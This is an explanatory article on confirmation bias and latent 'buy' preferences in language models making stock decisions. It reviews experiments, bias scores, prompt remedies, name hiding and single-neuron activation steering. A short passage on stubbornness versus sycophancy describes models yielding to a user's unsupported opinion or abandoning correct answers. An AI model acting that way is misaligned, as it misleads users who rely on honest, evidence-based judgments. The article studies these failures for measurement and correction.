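# Reducing confirmation bias and the effects of built-in preferences in language model decisions

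## What confirmation bias and latent preference mean in a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies use such models to inform, and sometimes make, decisions about which stock to buy, which source to trust or how likely an event is. Confirmation bias, which psychologists first described in people, is the habit of seeking, weighing or reading evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. In language models it often occurs with a latent preference, a systematic lean toward some options that appears even when the evidence for each side is equal.

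Suppose an investment firm asks a model whether to buy or sell shares in a company. The prompt gives two reasons to buy, each predicting a 5% rise in the price, and three reasons to sell, each predicting a 5% fall. With no other information, the sensible answer is to sell. A model that answers "buy" has either relied on an opinion of its own or given too little weight to the three reasons to sell. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested six language models on decisions of this form in *Your AI, Not Your View*.

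A language model's own opinions can only come from training. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers inside it, until the model predicts a very large body of text well. The parameters keep much of what the text contained, including which companies writers tended to praise. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, or training knowledge. The prompt is the text a user supplies when using the model, and it doesn't change the parameters. As Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) point out in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, a model's answer to a factual question depends on both its parametric knowledge and the prompt. The two can conflict, for example when the parameters reflect last year's enthusiasm for a company but the prompt contains this morning's bad results.

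A model's *prior lean* is how far it favours one option before it takes the supplied evidence into account. Its *evidence sensitivity* is how much its decisions change when the balance of evidence changes. *Counter-evidence* is evidence against the option the model already favours, so a reason to sell is counter-evidence for a model that leans toward buying and supporting evidence for one that leans toward selling. A *latent preference* is the tendency to choose one option that an observer sees when the evidence is equal. A model can have a latent preference without any prior lean, as the arithmetic below shows.

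### The human case

The usual reference for confirmation bias in people is Nickerson's *Confirmation Bias* (1998), a review of psychological experiments. Nickerson used the term for "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence", which excludes a lawyer deliberately building one side of a case. Three of the kinds of behaviour the review covers matter for language models.

Biased search means collecting mainly the evidence that would support a favoured idea. For example, people who have guessed the rule behind a series of numbers tend to test only series that fit their guess. Biased weighing means having all the evidence but giving more weight to the part that supports the idea, often by discrediting or explaining away the rest. Biased interpretation means reading the same piece of evidence differently depending on what one expects. In one experiment that Nickerson describes,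 two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking a school test. The group that believed the child came from a wealthy background judged the performance above grade level, and the group that believed the child came from a poor background judged it below.

A model that writes its own search queries can favor one side in what it searches for. When a model is given a fixed list of reasons, as in the stock example, it does no searching, so any fault must come from how it reads or weighs those reasons, or from the preference it started with.

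Nickerson also found that people treat evidence one-sidedly even when they have no stake in the answer. The behaviour therefore does not require a wish to be right, which makes the idea easier to apply to software. In a language model, "bias" describes a pattern in how answers depend on evidence, and does not require the model to hold beliefs as people do. Shapira and colleagues concede that they cannot directly establish what a model "thinks" beyond what it says, and they look for behavioural evidence instead. The "belief" can also come from the wording of the user's question rather than from training, and Kim and Torr (2025) apply Nickerson's definition to such cases in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*.

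### Two faults that give the same answer

Bayes' rule is the standard rule in probability theory for revising an opinion in the light of evidence. It is simplest in odds. Odds of 3 to 1 for buying mean that buying is three times as likely as selling to be the right decision, which is a probability of 3/(3+1), or 75%. Each item of evidence has a likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing that item if buying is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if selling is right. Then:

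posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of item 1 × likelihood ratio of item 2 × …

A reason to buy with a ratio of 2 doubles the odds of buying, and an equally strong reason to sell halves them. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the items are independent, so two reports of the same earnings figure should not count twice. An item with a ratio of 1 carries no information and should not change the odds, but Nickerson cites experiments with coloured beads in which people became more confident after seeing such items.

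Now take two imaginary models and give both of them the stock decision, with two reasons for buying and three against.

Suppose two models each see two reasons to buy and three reasons to sell. Model A starts with odds of 3 to 1 for buying and weighs the evidence fairly, so each reason to buy doubles its odds and each reason to sell halves them. Its odds become 3 × 2 × 2 ÷ (2 × 2 × 2) = 1.5, so it buys with probability 60%. Model B starts at even odds and also doubles them for each reason to buy, but it divides them by only √2, about 1.41, for each reason to sell. Its odds become 2 × 2 ÷ (√2 × √2 × √2) ≈ 1.41, so it buys with probability 59%. A model that started at even odds and weighed the evidence fairly would buy with probability 33%.

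Both models are far from 33%, and telling 60% from 59% would take an unrealistic number of trials. The *flip rate*, the share of trials in which a model abandons its favoured option when counter-evidence is stronger, would not distinguish the models either. If each model chooses in proportion to its probabilities, both flip about 40% of the time.

Balanced evidence separates them, provided that the tester varies how much of it there is:

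| Reasons for / against | Model A buys | Model B buys | Even start, fair weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 3 | 60% | 59% | 33% |
| none | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 / 1 | 75% | 59% | 50% |
| 2 / 2 | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| 4 / 4 | 75% | 80% | 50% |

Model A stays at 75% however many items arrive, because equal and opposite items cancel and leave the starting point exposed. Model B drifts further toward buying with every balanced pair, since each pair multiplies its odds by 2/√2. Model B therefore shows a latent preference under equal evidence although it has no prior lean. (It is a simplified case of confirmation bias, since a model that starts even has no opinion to protect when the first item arrives. The even start isolates the weighing. A real model may well combine the two faults.)

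The right remedy depends on this difference. Model A needs to start at even odds, which would bring its answer on the original decision to the correct 33%. Model B needs to weigh opposing items differently. Changing Model B's starting odds to 1 to 2 instead would make it neutral only when it has two reasons on each side. A tester who checked only that case would miss that the model now leans toward selling when it has no evidence (a 33% probability of buying) and toward buying when it has four reasons on each side (67%).

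### Measuring lean and sensitivity in real models

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, offer a practical way to separate a lean from a weak response to evidence. They use a *bias score*, π: the number of buy decisions minus the number of sell decisions, divided by their sum. It runs from −1 (always sell) to 1 (always buy), and on balanced evidence it measures the latent preference. They then varied the mix from four items against to four in favour and fitted the scores with an S-shaped curve:

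π(x) = tanh(k(x − δ))

In this formula, x is the balance of evidence, δ is the balance at which the model buys and sells equally often, and k is how steeply its decisions respond to the evidence. If δ is negative, the evidence must favour selling before the model becomes neutral. The curve is Bayes' rule in another notation, because a model that buys with probability p has a bias score of 2p − 1, which equals the hyperbolic tangent of half the logarithm of the odds of buying. So −kδ is the part of the decision already present when the evidence is balanced, and kx is the part that the evidence adds.

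For Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba with downloadable parameters, Park and colleagues found a δ of −0.346 and a slope k of 1.806. These values give odds of roughly 3.5 to 1 for buying on balanced evidence, a little more than Model A's. Gemma-4-12B and Mistral-24B had a δ close to zero, so neither leans toward or against buying. Their slopes were 2.817 and 1.903, which means Gemma's decisions follow the evidence more closely than Mistral's.

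When the total stays at four items, selective discounting also shows up in the fit as a shift in δ. On a scale of x from −1 to 1, Model A would have δ = −0.40 and k = 1.39, and Model B would have δ = −0.33 and k = 1.04. Model B's lower slope helps tell the two apart only if we already know what slope a fair model would have. Varying the number of balanced items is still a clearer way to check where a lean comes from.

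Another reason to distrust a single reading is that two models can give the same answer now and respond very differently to new evidence. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of a coin and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both put the chance of heads at 50%. If neither had any initial view of the coin, one more head should move the first to 60% and the second only to about 51%. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models of 8 to 397 billion parameters on coin tosses. It measured how many tosses' worth of weight each model gave its current estimate, by adding new tosses and seeing how far the estimate moved. A record of 64 tosses should carry the weight of 64 tosses. Depending on the model, it carried the weight of 20 to 53 when written out toss by toss, and 9 to 151 when given as a summary of the counts. The largest models came no closer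 to 64 than the smallest. Coin tosses are very different from investment decisions, but they have an exact right answer, which investment decisions lack. The result suggests that how evidence is presented can change how firmly a model holds to its estimate.

Language models sometimes give their prior views too little weight. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) studied what happens when an outside source proposes an answer, such as a calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 (the correct value is 127). They express preferences between two answers as log odds, and write the model's final preference as its earlier preference multiplied by a weight, plus a term for the evidence. Bayes' rule sets that weight at one, but on arithmetic tasks they measured weights from 0.20 to 0.65. A weight of 0.4 would shrink prior odds of 3 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1. The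 models still accepted an outside answer more readily when they already found it plausible.

### When a lean is no error

A strong prior based on real knowledge is not a mistake. If Model A's 3 to 1 prior is well founded, then 60% is the correct answer to the stock question, and a remedy that lowered it to 33% would discard information. A majority of opposing items shows that a model should have changed its answer only if the prior should have been even and the items are equally strong.

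The task can settle part of this. Park and colleagues instruct the model to pick the direction the evidence leans toward, which leaves little room for its general opinion of the company. The purpose of the decision also matters. They note that neutrality is not always the right target in investing, because the right stance depends on the investor's mandate and on market conditions. A model can also be right and still be biased, since confirmation bias, as Nickerson observes, can make a well-founded belief stronger than its evidence warrants. Shapira and colleagues similarly conclude that one should judge revisions by the support available at the time, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a baseless claim sometimes turns out to be true.

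### Two tests for a remedy

Any correction therefore has to reduce the model's unwanted bias while keeping its decisions responsive to good evidence. Reducing bias alone is easy, since a model that decided every case at random would have a bias score near zero but would be useless. Testers can check for bias by giving the model balanced evidence in different amounts. To check responsiveness, they need to vary the strength of the evidence and see whether the model's decisions still follow it.

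A model should change its answer only for good reasons, because changing it too easily is also a failure. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish *stubbornness*, which is keeping an earlier answer when information in the prompt warrants a change, from *sycophancy*, which is yielding to a user's unsupported opinion. They warn that reducing one may worsen the other. A stubborn model gives real evidence a likelihood ratio too close to 1, while a sycophantic model treats a bare assertion as evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) draws a similar line between unsupported yielding, where a model gives up a correct answer because someone objects, and rational updating, where it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence.

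The benchmark's conflicting passages are false by design, and its rules require the model to follow them anyway, so a model that keeps to a true answer counts as stubborn. That is reasonable for testing whether a model uses the information it receives, but a high stubbornness score may partly reflect sound prior knowledge.

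## Stock decisions under mixed evidence: the experiment that linked preference to stubbornness

Researchers call a clash between a model's training knowledge and its prompt a *knowledge conflict*. Early experiments mostly created these conflicts with factual questions, where a model may be right to ignore the prompt. Lee and colleagues asked about stocks and used invented evidence, so that no remembered fact could settle the answer. They concluded that language models favour certain kinds of stock, and that the models with the strongest preferences are the most resistant to contrary evidence. They make a good case for the preferences but a weaker one for the stubbornness, because a model with a strong preference would rarely flip its decision even if it weighed every item fairly.

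### The earlier result on factual questions

Lee and colleagues built on *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), which tested eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. Xie's team first asked each model a question with no supporting material and had it write a passage explaining its answer. ChatGPT then wrote an equally fluent passage for a different answer. If a model had named Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, for example, the opposing passage might name Jeff Dean. The team discarded passages that did not support their answers. It also discarded questions on which a model changed its answer when given its own passage. Each model then chose between its original answer, the opposing answer and "uncertain".

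GPT-4 answered questions about people, places and works from a set called PopQA. Leaving aside "uncertain" replies, it kept its original answer 8.9% of the time when it saw only two passages that contradicted that answer. It kept its answer 65.4% of the time when one passage supported it and one contradicted it, and 50.3% of the time when one supported it and two contradicted it. Xie and colleagues called this a strong confirmation bias.

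Earlier researchers had found models stubborn even when the opposing passage was the only one they were given. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the disagreement to the quality of the evidence. The earlier experiments had swapped one name for another in a passage and left the rest unchanged, which could give a model good reason to distrust the result. For example, a passage could describe London as the capital of the USA and home of the Washington Monument.

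Part of GPT-4's jump from 8.9% to 65.4% is not due to bias, because a fair reader with no opinion would pick each answer half the time when one passage supports each. The 65.4% should therefore be compared with 50%. ChatGPT chose its own answer 43.0% of the time, which shows no lean toward it. On PopQA, seven of the eight models sided with a two-to-one majority of passages more than half the time. Only three did so on a second dataset, made up of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning.

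The better evidence that models weigh the two sides unequally comes from adding the same number of passages to each side. When each side went from one passage to two, ChatGPT kept its original answer 63.3% of the time, up from 43.0%, and six other models also moved toward their original answers on PopQA. A prior lean alone would not have changed the rate. But the extra passages included human-written text from Wikipedia, so the two added passages may not have been equally strong.

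### How the stock experiment worked

Lee and colleagues chose 427 companies that had stayed in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, for five years, because they wanted companies that were likely to be in the models' training data. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro then wrote eight pieces of fictional evidence for each company, 3,416 in all. Half were reasons to buy and half were reasons to sell, and each half included both descriptions of events and arguments based on financial figures. Every piece predicted a price change of exactly 5%. For instance, one reason to sell eBay was that slowing sales in international markets would reduce revenue and lower the share price by 5%.

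The team tested GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-flash, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B, Llama4-Scout and Mistral-24B. Each model had to answer "buy" or "sell" and could not decline. To find its preferences, the researchers gave it equal numbers of buy and sell items, with ten trials per stock in three sets. They shuffled the items each time, which was a sensible precaution because Xie and colleagues had found that order could affect a model's answer. Llama2-7B, a small model, kept its original answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% of the time when the opposing passage did.

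From these decisions the researchers calculated bias scores. They then sorted the stocks into groups, such as industries, and picked the group in which each model's preference was strongest. For stocks in that group they strengthened the counter-evidence and measured the flip rate in two ways:

φ_vol = N_flip / N, when there are more items against the preference than for it

φ_int = N_flip / N, when the numbers are equal but each opposing item predicts a larger move

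N is the number of trials, and N_flip is the number in which the model decided against its preference. A test of volume might set three reasons to sell against two reasons to buy. A test of intensity might set a predicted rise of 5% against a predicted fall of (5 + Δ)%, where Δ was 1, 3, 5 or 10.

### Which stocks the models preferred

DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.92 on technology companies and about 0.65 in its lowest sectors, while GPT-4.1's scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.13. DeepSeek-V3 bought technology shares in 96% of balanced trials, and bought in more than 80% even in its lowest-scoring sectors. Most of its lean was therefore a general tendency to answer "buy", with a smaller added preference for technology.

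An earlier version of the paper ignored the sign of the score, so always selling a stock counted the same as always buying it. Ignoring the sign makes weak preferences look stronger than they are. A model that chose to buy or sell with equal probability in each of ten trials would average about 0.25 on the unsigned score, because ten random choices seldom split evenly. Mistral-24B's sector scores of 0.32 to 0.47 in that version are therefore not far above chance. Park and colleagues later reported an overall signed score of −0.029 for the model.

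The size results in the earlier version also use unsigned scores. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 on the quarter of companies with the highest market value and 0.67 on the quarter with the lowest, while GPT-4.1 scored nearly the same on both, at 0.43 and 0.40. Four of the six models showed a statistically significant gap between the size groups where they scored highest and lowest. The researchers picked those two groups after seeing the scores, which makes a significant gap easier to find, but DeepSeek's steady decline across all four groups, from the largest companies to the smallest, is hard to attribute to chance.

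Lee and colleagues suggest that models form stronger opinions of large companies because the training text contains more about them. *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models* (Dimino, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) also found that Qwen models were more confident about larger firms when comparing about 150 US companies with one another. Neither result is much evidence about very small companies. Even the bottom quarter in the stock experiment consisted of S&P 500 members.

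The researchers also compared two styles of investing. A momentum investor expects a price trend to continue, and a contrarian investor expects it to reverse. Each style supplied the reason to buy in half of the trials and the reason to sell in the other half, so a general lean toward buying could not favour either style. All six models chose the contrarian view more often than the momentum view. The gap between the two views' win rates was 68 percentage points for Qwen3-235B and 3 for Gemini-2.5-flash.

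The significance tests on this comparison are puzzling. Mistral-24B's 31-point gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.58), but DeepSeek-V3's smaller gap of 25 points was highly significant (p < 0.001). If both tests used the same number of decisions, the larger gap should have had the smaller p-value. I would trust the direction of the gap, which the models share, more than any single model's figure.

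### How often they changed their decisions

When all the evidence opposed a model's preference, all six models had flip rates near 1.0, so none of them ignored counter-evidence altogether. Flip rates dropped sharply when the prompt also included some supporting evidence, even though most of the evidence still opposed the preference. Llama4-Scout and DeepSeek-V3, which had the strongest preferences, flipped least, especially when the opposing majority was small. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-flash flipped more often.

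In one recorded answer, the model received one item predicting a 5% rise for the oil services company Halliburton and two predicting 5% falls, and it chose to buy, citing "a net positive outlook". For Diamondback Energy, it received two reasons on each side and wrote that "the net effect is positive", even though the predicted changes added up to zero.

In the intensity test, most models had flip rates below 60% even at the largest increment, where each opposing item predicted a 15% move and each supporting item a 5% move. This is stronger evidence of poor weighing than the volume test, because adding up the predictions gives a clear answer. But judging by the win rates, Gemini-2.5-flash would already go against its slight contrarian preference in about 49% of trials with equally strong items, while Qwen3-235B would go against its own preference in about 16%. Gemini's flip rate is therefore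 higher partly because its preference was so weak. A fair comparison measures how far each model's rate rose from its own starting point.

### How a lean alone lowers the flip rate

The same problem affects the volume test. On balanced evidence, a model with a buying lean of π already sells in a share (1 − π)/2 of trials. That is 5% for a model with a bias score of 0.9 and 45% for one with a score of 0.1. Suppose that both models weigh evidence in exactly the same way, with each item multiplying or dividing the odds of buying by 8, and that both choose in proportion to those odds. Their flip rates would be:

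| Evidence | Bias score 0.9 | Bias score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers for and against | 5% | 45% |
| Two for, three against | 30% | 87% |
| None for, three against | 96% | More than 99% |

These invented models reproduce the main pattern in the experiment, even though neither discounts any evidence. Both flip when given only counter-evidence, both flip less often when the evidence is mixed, and the one with the stronger preference looks far more stubborn. The correlation Lee and colleagues found between preference and stubbornness is what one would expect if the bias score and the flip rate both reflected the same prior lean. Discounting counter-evidence, as Model B does, could also produce it.

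Three items against two is also a much weaker signal than three against none. In the table, opposing items cancel in pairs and leave a single item. The real signal may be weaker still, because Kawada and Kellis found that when models receive several pieces of evidence in sequence, the combined effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. If a third reason to sell adds less than the first did, a majority of one will move a model only slightly, whichever option it prefers. That might be reasonable here, since one program wrote all the items to the same template and they may not be independent.

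The table below shows how large a drop is ordinary in real models. Its last two columns come from curves that Park and colleagues, who include several of the original researchers, fitted to the decisions of five models.

| Model | Bias score | Sells with 1 for, 3 against | Sells with 0 for, 4 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.623 | 68% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.575 | 64% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.095 | 81% | 95% |
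| Gemma-4-12B | 0.000 | 94% | More than 99% |
| Mistral-24B | −0.029 | 88% | 98% |

Every model sells less often when one supporting item replaces an opposing one. The drop is between about 5 and 15 percentage points for the three models with little or no lean, and more than 25 points for the two that lean toward buying. So a sharp fall in the flip rate is partly normal behaviour and partly the effect of the lean.

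### What the entropy comparison adds

Lee and colleagues also looked at how undecided two of the models were, using the probabilities that each assigned to the words "buy" and "sell". Their measure was Shannon entropy:

H = −P(buy) log₂ P(buy) − P(sell) log₂ P(sell)

Entropy is 1 bit when the two options are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain. On balanced evidence, DeepSeek-V3 had low entropy and GPT-4.1 had high entropy. When most of the evidence was counter-evidence, DeepSeek's entropy rose sharply and GPT-4.1's fell, leaving DeepSeek's higher. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek was experiencing something like cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when facts contradict their beliefs.

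Models that weigh evidence fairly would show the same reversal. A model with odds of 9 to 1 for buying has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Evidence of 4 to 1 against buying lowers its odds to 2.25 to 1 and raises its entropy to 0.89 bits. The same evidence lowers the entropy of a model that starts at even odds from 1 bit to 0.72, because it moves that model away from even odds and the first model toward them.

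The rise in DeepSeek's entropy is, if anything, a good sign. If the counter-evidence had not affected the model, its confidence would have stayed the same.

### Limits of the experiment and later criticism

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a single model wrote all of their evidence, and that reducing the strength of an argument to one percentage leaves out much of what real investors read. They chose Gemini-2.5-Pro as the writer because it was not among the six models under test. But Gemini-2.5-flash, from the same family, was one of the six, and it was the most flexible model in the intensity test. Its weak preference is a more likely explanation than the shared family, but a second writer from another company would have shown whether the shared family mattered. The researchers add that they tested the models at one point in time, and that preferences may change from one version of a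 model to the next.

They also doubted that the test would work on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Such a model could add up the percentages, so its decision would reflect arithmetic more than bias. The one reasoning model that Park and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-R1-14B, only partly supports this. It had a small lean, but its decisions followed the balance of evidence less closely than those of the other four models, with a slope of 1.557. Given two reasons on each side for Exxon Mobil, it wrote that the points were balanced but chose to buy because strong earnings "might outweigh" temporary problems. It is a small model by the standards of late 2026, so larger reasoning models may well do better.

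Another difficulty is that neither experiment let the models decline to trade, which is the sensible response to perfectly balanced evidence. Park and colleagues also had each model give its single most probable answer, so even a slight inclination to buy counted as a full decision to buy. A bias score of 0.6 could therefore reflect a slight inclination to buy that appears across most stocks, rather than a strong preference for buying.

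Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, object to forced guesses for a similar reason. Their position paper, which shares several authors with the stock experiment, reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that each of five common biases was discussed in at most 28% of them. One of the five is that training tends to reward confident answers over admissions of uncertainty. They want tests to include an option such as "No Trade" and to score it as a valid answer. A forced choice is still useful for measuring a preference, since a model that always abstained would not show which way it leans. Asking the question both with and without the option to abstain would show whether the preference is strong enough to affect a model that is free to decline.

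Kong and colleagues also warn against studying only companies that survived, and the 427 stocks are such a group. This matters less here than in a test of trading profits, because Lee and colleagues made no claim about returns. But their results may not carry over to companies in distress, for which a model's built-in preference could be negative.

The position paper also recommends changing the company's name while keeping the rest of the prompt the same, which would help explain the lean. If the decision changes with the name, the model is drawing on what it learned about the company. If the model keeps buying under any name, the cause is more likely a general tendency to answer "buy", which DeepSeek-V3's high scores in every sector already suggest.

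## Removing a lean toward buying: instructions, hidden names and a single-neuron adjustment

Hiding a company's name can help explain a model's lean and might also remove it. In August 2026 Park and colleagues compared hiding names with two written instructions and with adjusting a single number inside the model, which they call an investment-bias dial. Like Lee and colleagues, they gave each model equal numbers of reasons to buy and to sell, so a model with no lean would have a bias score near zero. They tested five models with downloadable parameters. Three had a lean, and the dial brought their scores close to zero while leaving the other two as they were. The written instructions helped some models but gave a lean to others that had none.

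### Three changes to the prompt

For the remedy they call *disclosure*, Park and colleagues told the model that earlier tests had shown it to favour buying (or selling) even on balanced evidence, and asked it to acknowledge and correct for this. If a model had no clear lean, they instead told it that tests had found no strong tendency and asked it to weigh both sides evenly. For the *analyst role*, they asked the model to act as a quantitative analyst with no preference for either decision, and to treat every company as anonymous. For *anonymisation*, they replaced the company's name and ticker (the short code that identifies a share) with "redacted" and asked the model to judge the financial evidence alone.

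These are the bias scores on balanced evidence:

| Model | No remedy | Disclosure | Analyst role | Hidden name | Dial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.575 | +0.492 | +0.274 | +0.401 | −0.010 |
| Llama-4-Scout | +0.623 | −0.546 | −0.180 | +0.003 | −0.026 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | +0.095 | +0.673 | +0.032 | +0.026 | +0.010 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.000 | +0.856 | +0.341 | +0.291 | 0.000 |
| Mistral-24B | −0.029 | +1.000 | +0.497 | +0.650 | −0.029 |

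Disclosure, which included a request to weigh both sides evenly, did the most harm. It barely moved Qwen3-8B, which went from buying in 79% of trials to 75%. Llama-4-Scout overcorrected, from 81% to 23%. Mistral-24B went from buying in about half of its trials to buying in all of them. It is unclear why the request had this effect on a model that was already weighing both sides evenly.

The other two prompts reduced the lean in the three models that had one and created a lean in the two that did not. The bias score, averaged over the five models and ignoring direction, was 0.26 with no remedy, 0.26 with the analyst role, 0.27 with hidden names and 0.71 with disclosure. Adding one of these prompts without first measuring the model's lean is therefore as likely to do harm as good, at least with models like these.

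The comparison somewhat favours the single-neuron adjustment, because Park and colleagues tuned it for each model but did not tune the prompts in the same way. They chose the setting that brought each model's score near zero, which for Gemma and Mistral meant no adjustment. The analyst role and the anonymised prompt had the same wording for every model, and the disclosure prompt varied only with whether the model leaned and in which direction. If the prompts had also been tuned for each model, Mistral's would have been left unchanged. Trying twenty wordings on Qwen3-8B might have produced one that brought its score close to zero, although that wording might not have worked on another model.

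Hiding the names also partly shows where the lean comes from. Qwen3-8B kept about 70% of its bias score without the names, so most of its lean looks like a general tendency to answer "buy". Llama-4-Scout lost its lean entirely, which could mean that it had been relying on prior information about the companies. But the anonymised prompt also included an instruction to judge only the evidence, which may account for part of the change. Testing that instruction with the names left in would separate the two effects. The evidence can also identify a company without naming it. In one of its answers about Boeing, Qwen3-8B cites reduced deliveries of the 737 MAX, an aircraft that only Boeing makes.

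### Similar instructions in hiring and finance

Instructions have been just as unreliable in hiring. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) covers Gemma and Llama models that judged applicants of different races. In the hiring test, an instruction not to discriminate increased the measured bias by 137%, and adding that discrimination is illegal and unethical increased it by 141%. With several other wordings, including one that called it "very" important to ignore race, every applicant was rejected. A bias score alone would count this as a success because all races are treated alike, even though the decisions no longer depend on qualifications.

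*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that neither of two corrective prompts consistently reduced gender bias. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models gave women higher scores on Japanese-style résumés. Telling the models to disregard gender did not reduce the gap in any of them, but removing the candidates' names eliminated nearly all of it.

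Hiding names probably worked better with the résumés than in the stock test because the name was the main signal of gender, so hiding it removed most of the information that could trigger a gender bias. The bias in the stock test was a general tendency to answer "buy", which doesn't depend on seeing a name.

For *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), researchers at CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, sent 900 prompts to each of nine OpenAI models. The prompts described the same financial facts in either positive or negative terms. Defining this kind of bias in the prompt did little to reduce it. The largest improvement came when a person rewrote the prompt to present both perspectives. That remedy suits a bias caused by one-sided wording, but it would not help in Park and colleagues' test, where the prompt already presents both sides.

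### What a hidden name takes with it

A company's name can carry useful information. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a firm that announces 10,000 layoffs. At a struggling retailer the announcement suggests deepening trouble, while at a profitable technology company it may suggest disciplined management. With the name and the number masked, a model can't tell the two cases apart.

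The researchers tested how much masking reduced accuracy, using transcripts of companies' calls with investors. GPT-4o-mini read each transcript, with and without masking, and estimated the chance that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit within a year. All the calls in the main test took place after the model's training data ended, so it could not have remembered what happened next. Estimates from the original transcripts predicted the real downgrades better than estimates from the masked ones. When the researchers combined both estimates in one statistical model, the masked estimate did not significantly improve the prediction.

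To find out why, they had the model assess ten credit-risk factors and quote its evidence for each. About 41% of the loss arose because masking removed a reason or led the model to a different passage, and the other 59% because the model judged the same passage differently. Unlike Park and colleagues, they also masked numbers, places and other details. When they left one category unmasked at a time, keeping numbers and the names of companies and people helped most.

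The stock experiment could not have revealed this drawback, because each invented item states its effect on the share price, which real analysts' notes seldom do. A model therefore doesn't need to know anything about the company to use the item.

*Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) recommends running the same task with and without names and comparing the results. In one test, Claude chose the 20 most attractive shares from about 500 companies using only their financial figures. On average, seven of the 20 changed when it could see the tickers. Some of those changes are not due to the names, because two runs with the tickers visible would also differ somewhat. The health insurers Elevance and Cigna are better evidence, since they rose in the ranking in four of five runs when Claude could see who they were.

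Cuccarese does not claim that the anonymous list is better. An analyst can use the comparison to see how much the names matter, but must then decide whether the model should draw on its outside knowledge. In a parallel test on drug targets, hiding gene names changed more of the list when the signal in the data was weak. Perfectly balanced evidence is the extreme case of a weak signal, so a test that uses it will probably show a larger effect of names than everyday work would.

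### How activation steering works

The remedies so far change what the model reads. *Activation steering* instead changes numbers inside the model while it runs, without altering the prompt or the parameters. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which each layer updates. Steering adds to these numbers as they pass through the layers.

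*Contrastive activation addition* is a common way to decide what to add. The researcher collects two sets of prompts, for example one with only good news about companies and one with only bad news, and records the activations at a chosen layer. The steering vector d is the difference between the two averages:

d = average activations on set 1 − average activations on set 2

While the model processes a new prompt, the researcher replaces the activations h with h + m·d. A larger m pushes the model harder toward the behaviour in set 1, and a negative m pushes it toward set 2. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) traces this approach back to earlier methods that needed a separate classifier to determine how to change the activations. Researchers have since applied steering to honesty, refusals and, in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, attitudes to risk.

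Park and colleagues' dial applies the same idea to a single number inside the model. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which turns a token's list of activations into a set of intermediate numbers, then combines these into an update to the list. Each of these intermediate numbers is an *MLP coordinate*, often loosely called a neuron. In Qwen3-8B, the dial is coordinate 4099 in layer 23.

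If hⱼ stands for the intermediate numbers and wⱼ for the fixed list of parameters attached to each one, the update is:

update = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + h₃w₃ + …

Adding a constant Δ to one coordinate, hⱼ, adds Δ·wⱼ to the update. Since wⱼ has thousands of entries, changing that one coordinate changes the token's whole list of numbers. The single-neuron adjustment is therefore also a steering vector, whose direction comes from the model's own parameters.

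Park and colleagues screened coordinates by gradient to find one that strongly influences the choice between "buy" and "sell". A gradient measures how quickly an output changes when one internal number changes slightly. They then used one set of stocks to find the Δ at which the bias score crossed zero, and tested that value on other stocks. They added the same Δ at every token. The size of Δ can't be compared across models because each coordinate has its own scale. In DeepSeek-R1-14B the direction is reversed, so a positive Δ makes the model less inclined to buy.

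### What the dial changed

With Δ = −11.44, Qwen3-8B's bias score fell from +0.575 to −0.010, and 29.6% of its roughly 8,500 decisions changed. Llama-4-Scout's score fell from +0.623 to −0.026, and 32.5% of its decisions changed. Both percentages are close to the minimum needed to lower the scores this much. Lowering Qwen3-8B's score by 0.585 requires changing at least 29.3% of its decisions from "buy" to "sell", so hardly any can have changed from "sell" to "buy".

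With DeepSeek-R1-14B, by contrast, the adjustment changed 21.1% of decisions, although changing about 4% would have been enough to move its score from +0.095 to +0.010. Roughly 13% must have gone from "buy" to "sell" and 8% from "sell" to "buy". This model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a small push can change the course of that reasoning. In a pair of answers about Exxon Mobil, the text is identical for 831 characters and then diverges in how it weighs the evidence. The model leaned only slightly toward buying to begin with, so the adjustment disrupted many decisions for little gain.

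The model's stated reasons changed with its decisions. Given two reasons to buy Boeing shares and two to sell, Qwen3-8B first chose to buy. Its stated reason was that defence contracts and efficiency gains would raise the price "despite production delays". With the single-neuron adjustment at its neutral setting, it chose to sell, and its stated reason was that the damage to cash flow outweighed the good news. The model writes its decision before its reason in this format, so the explanation may do little more than justify a choice already made.

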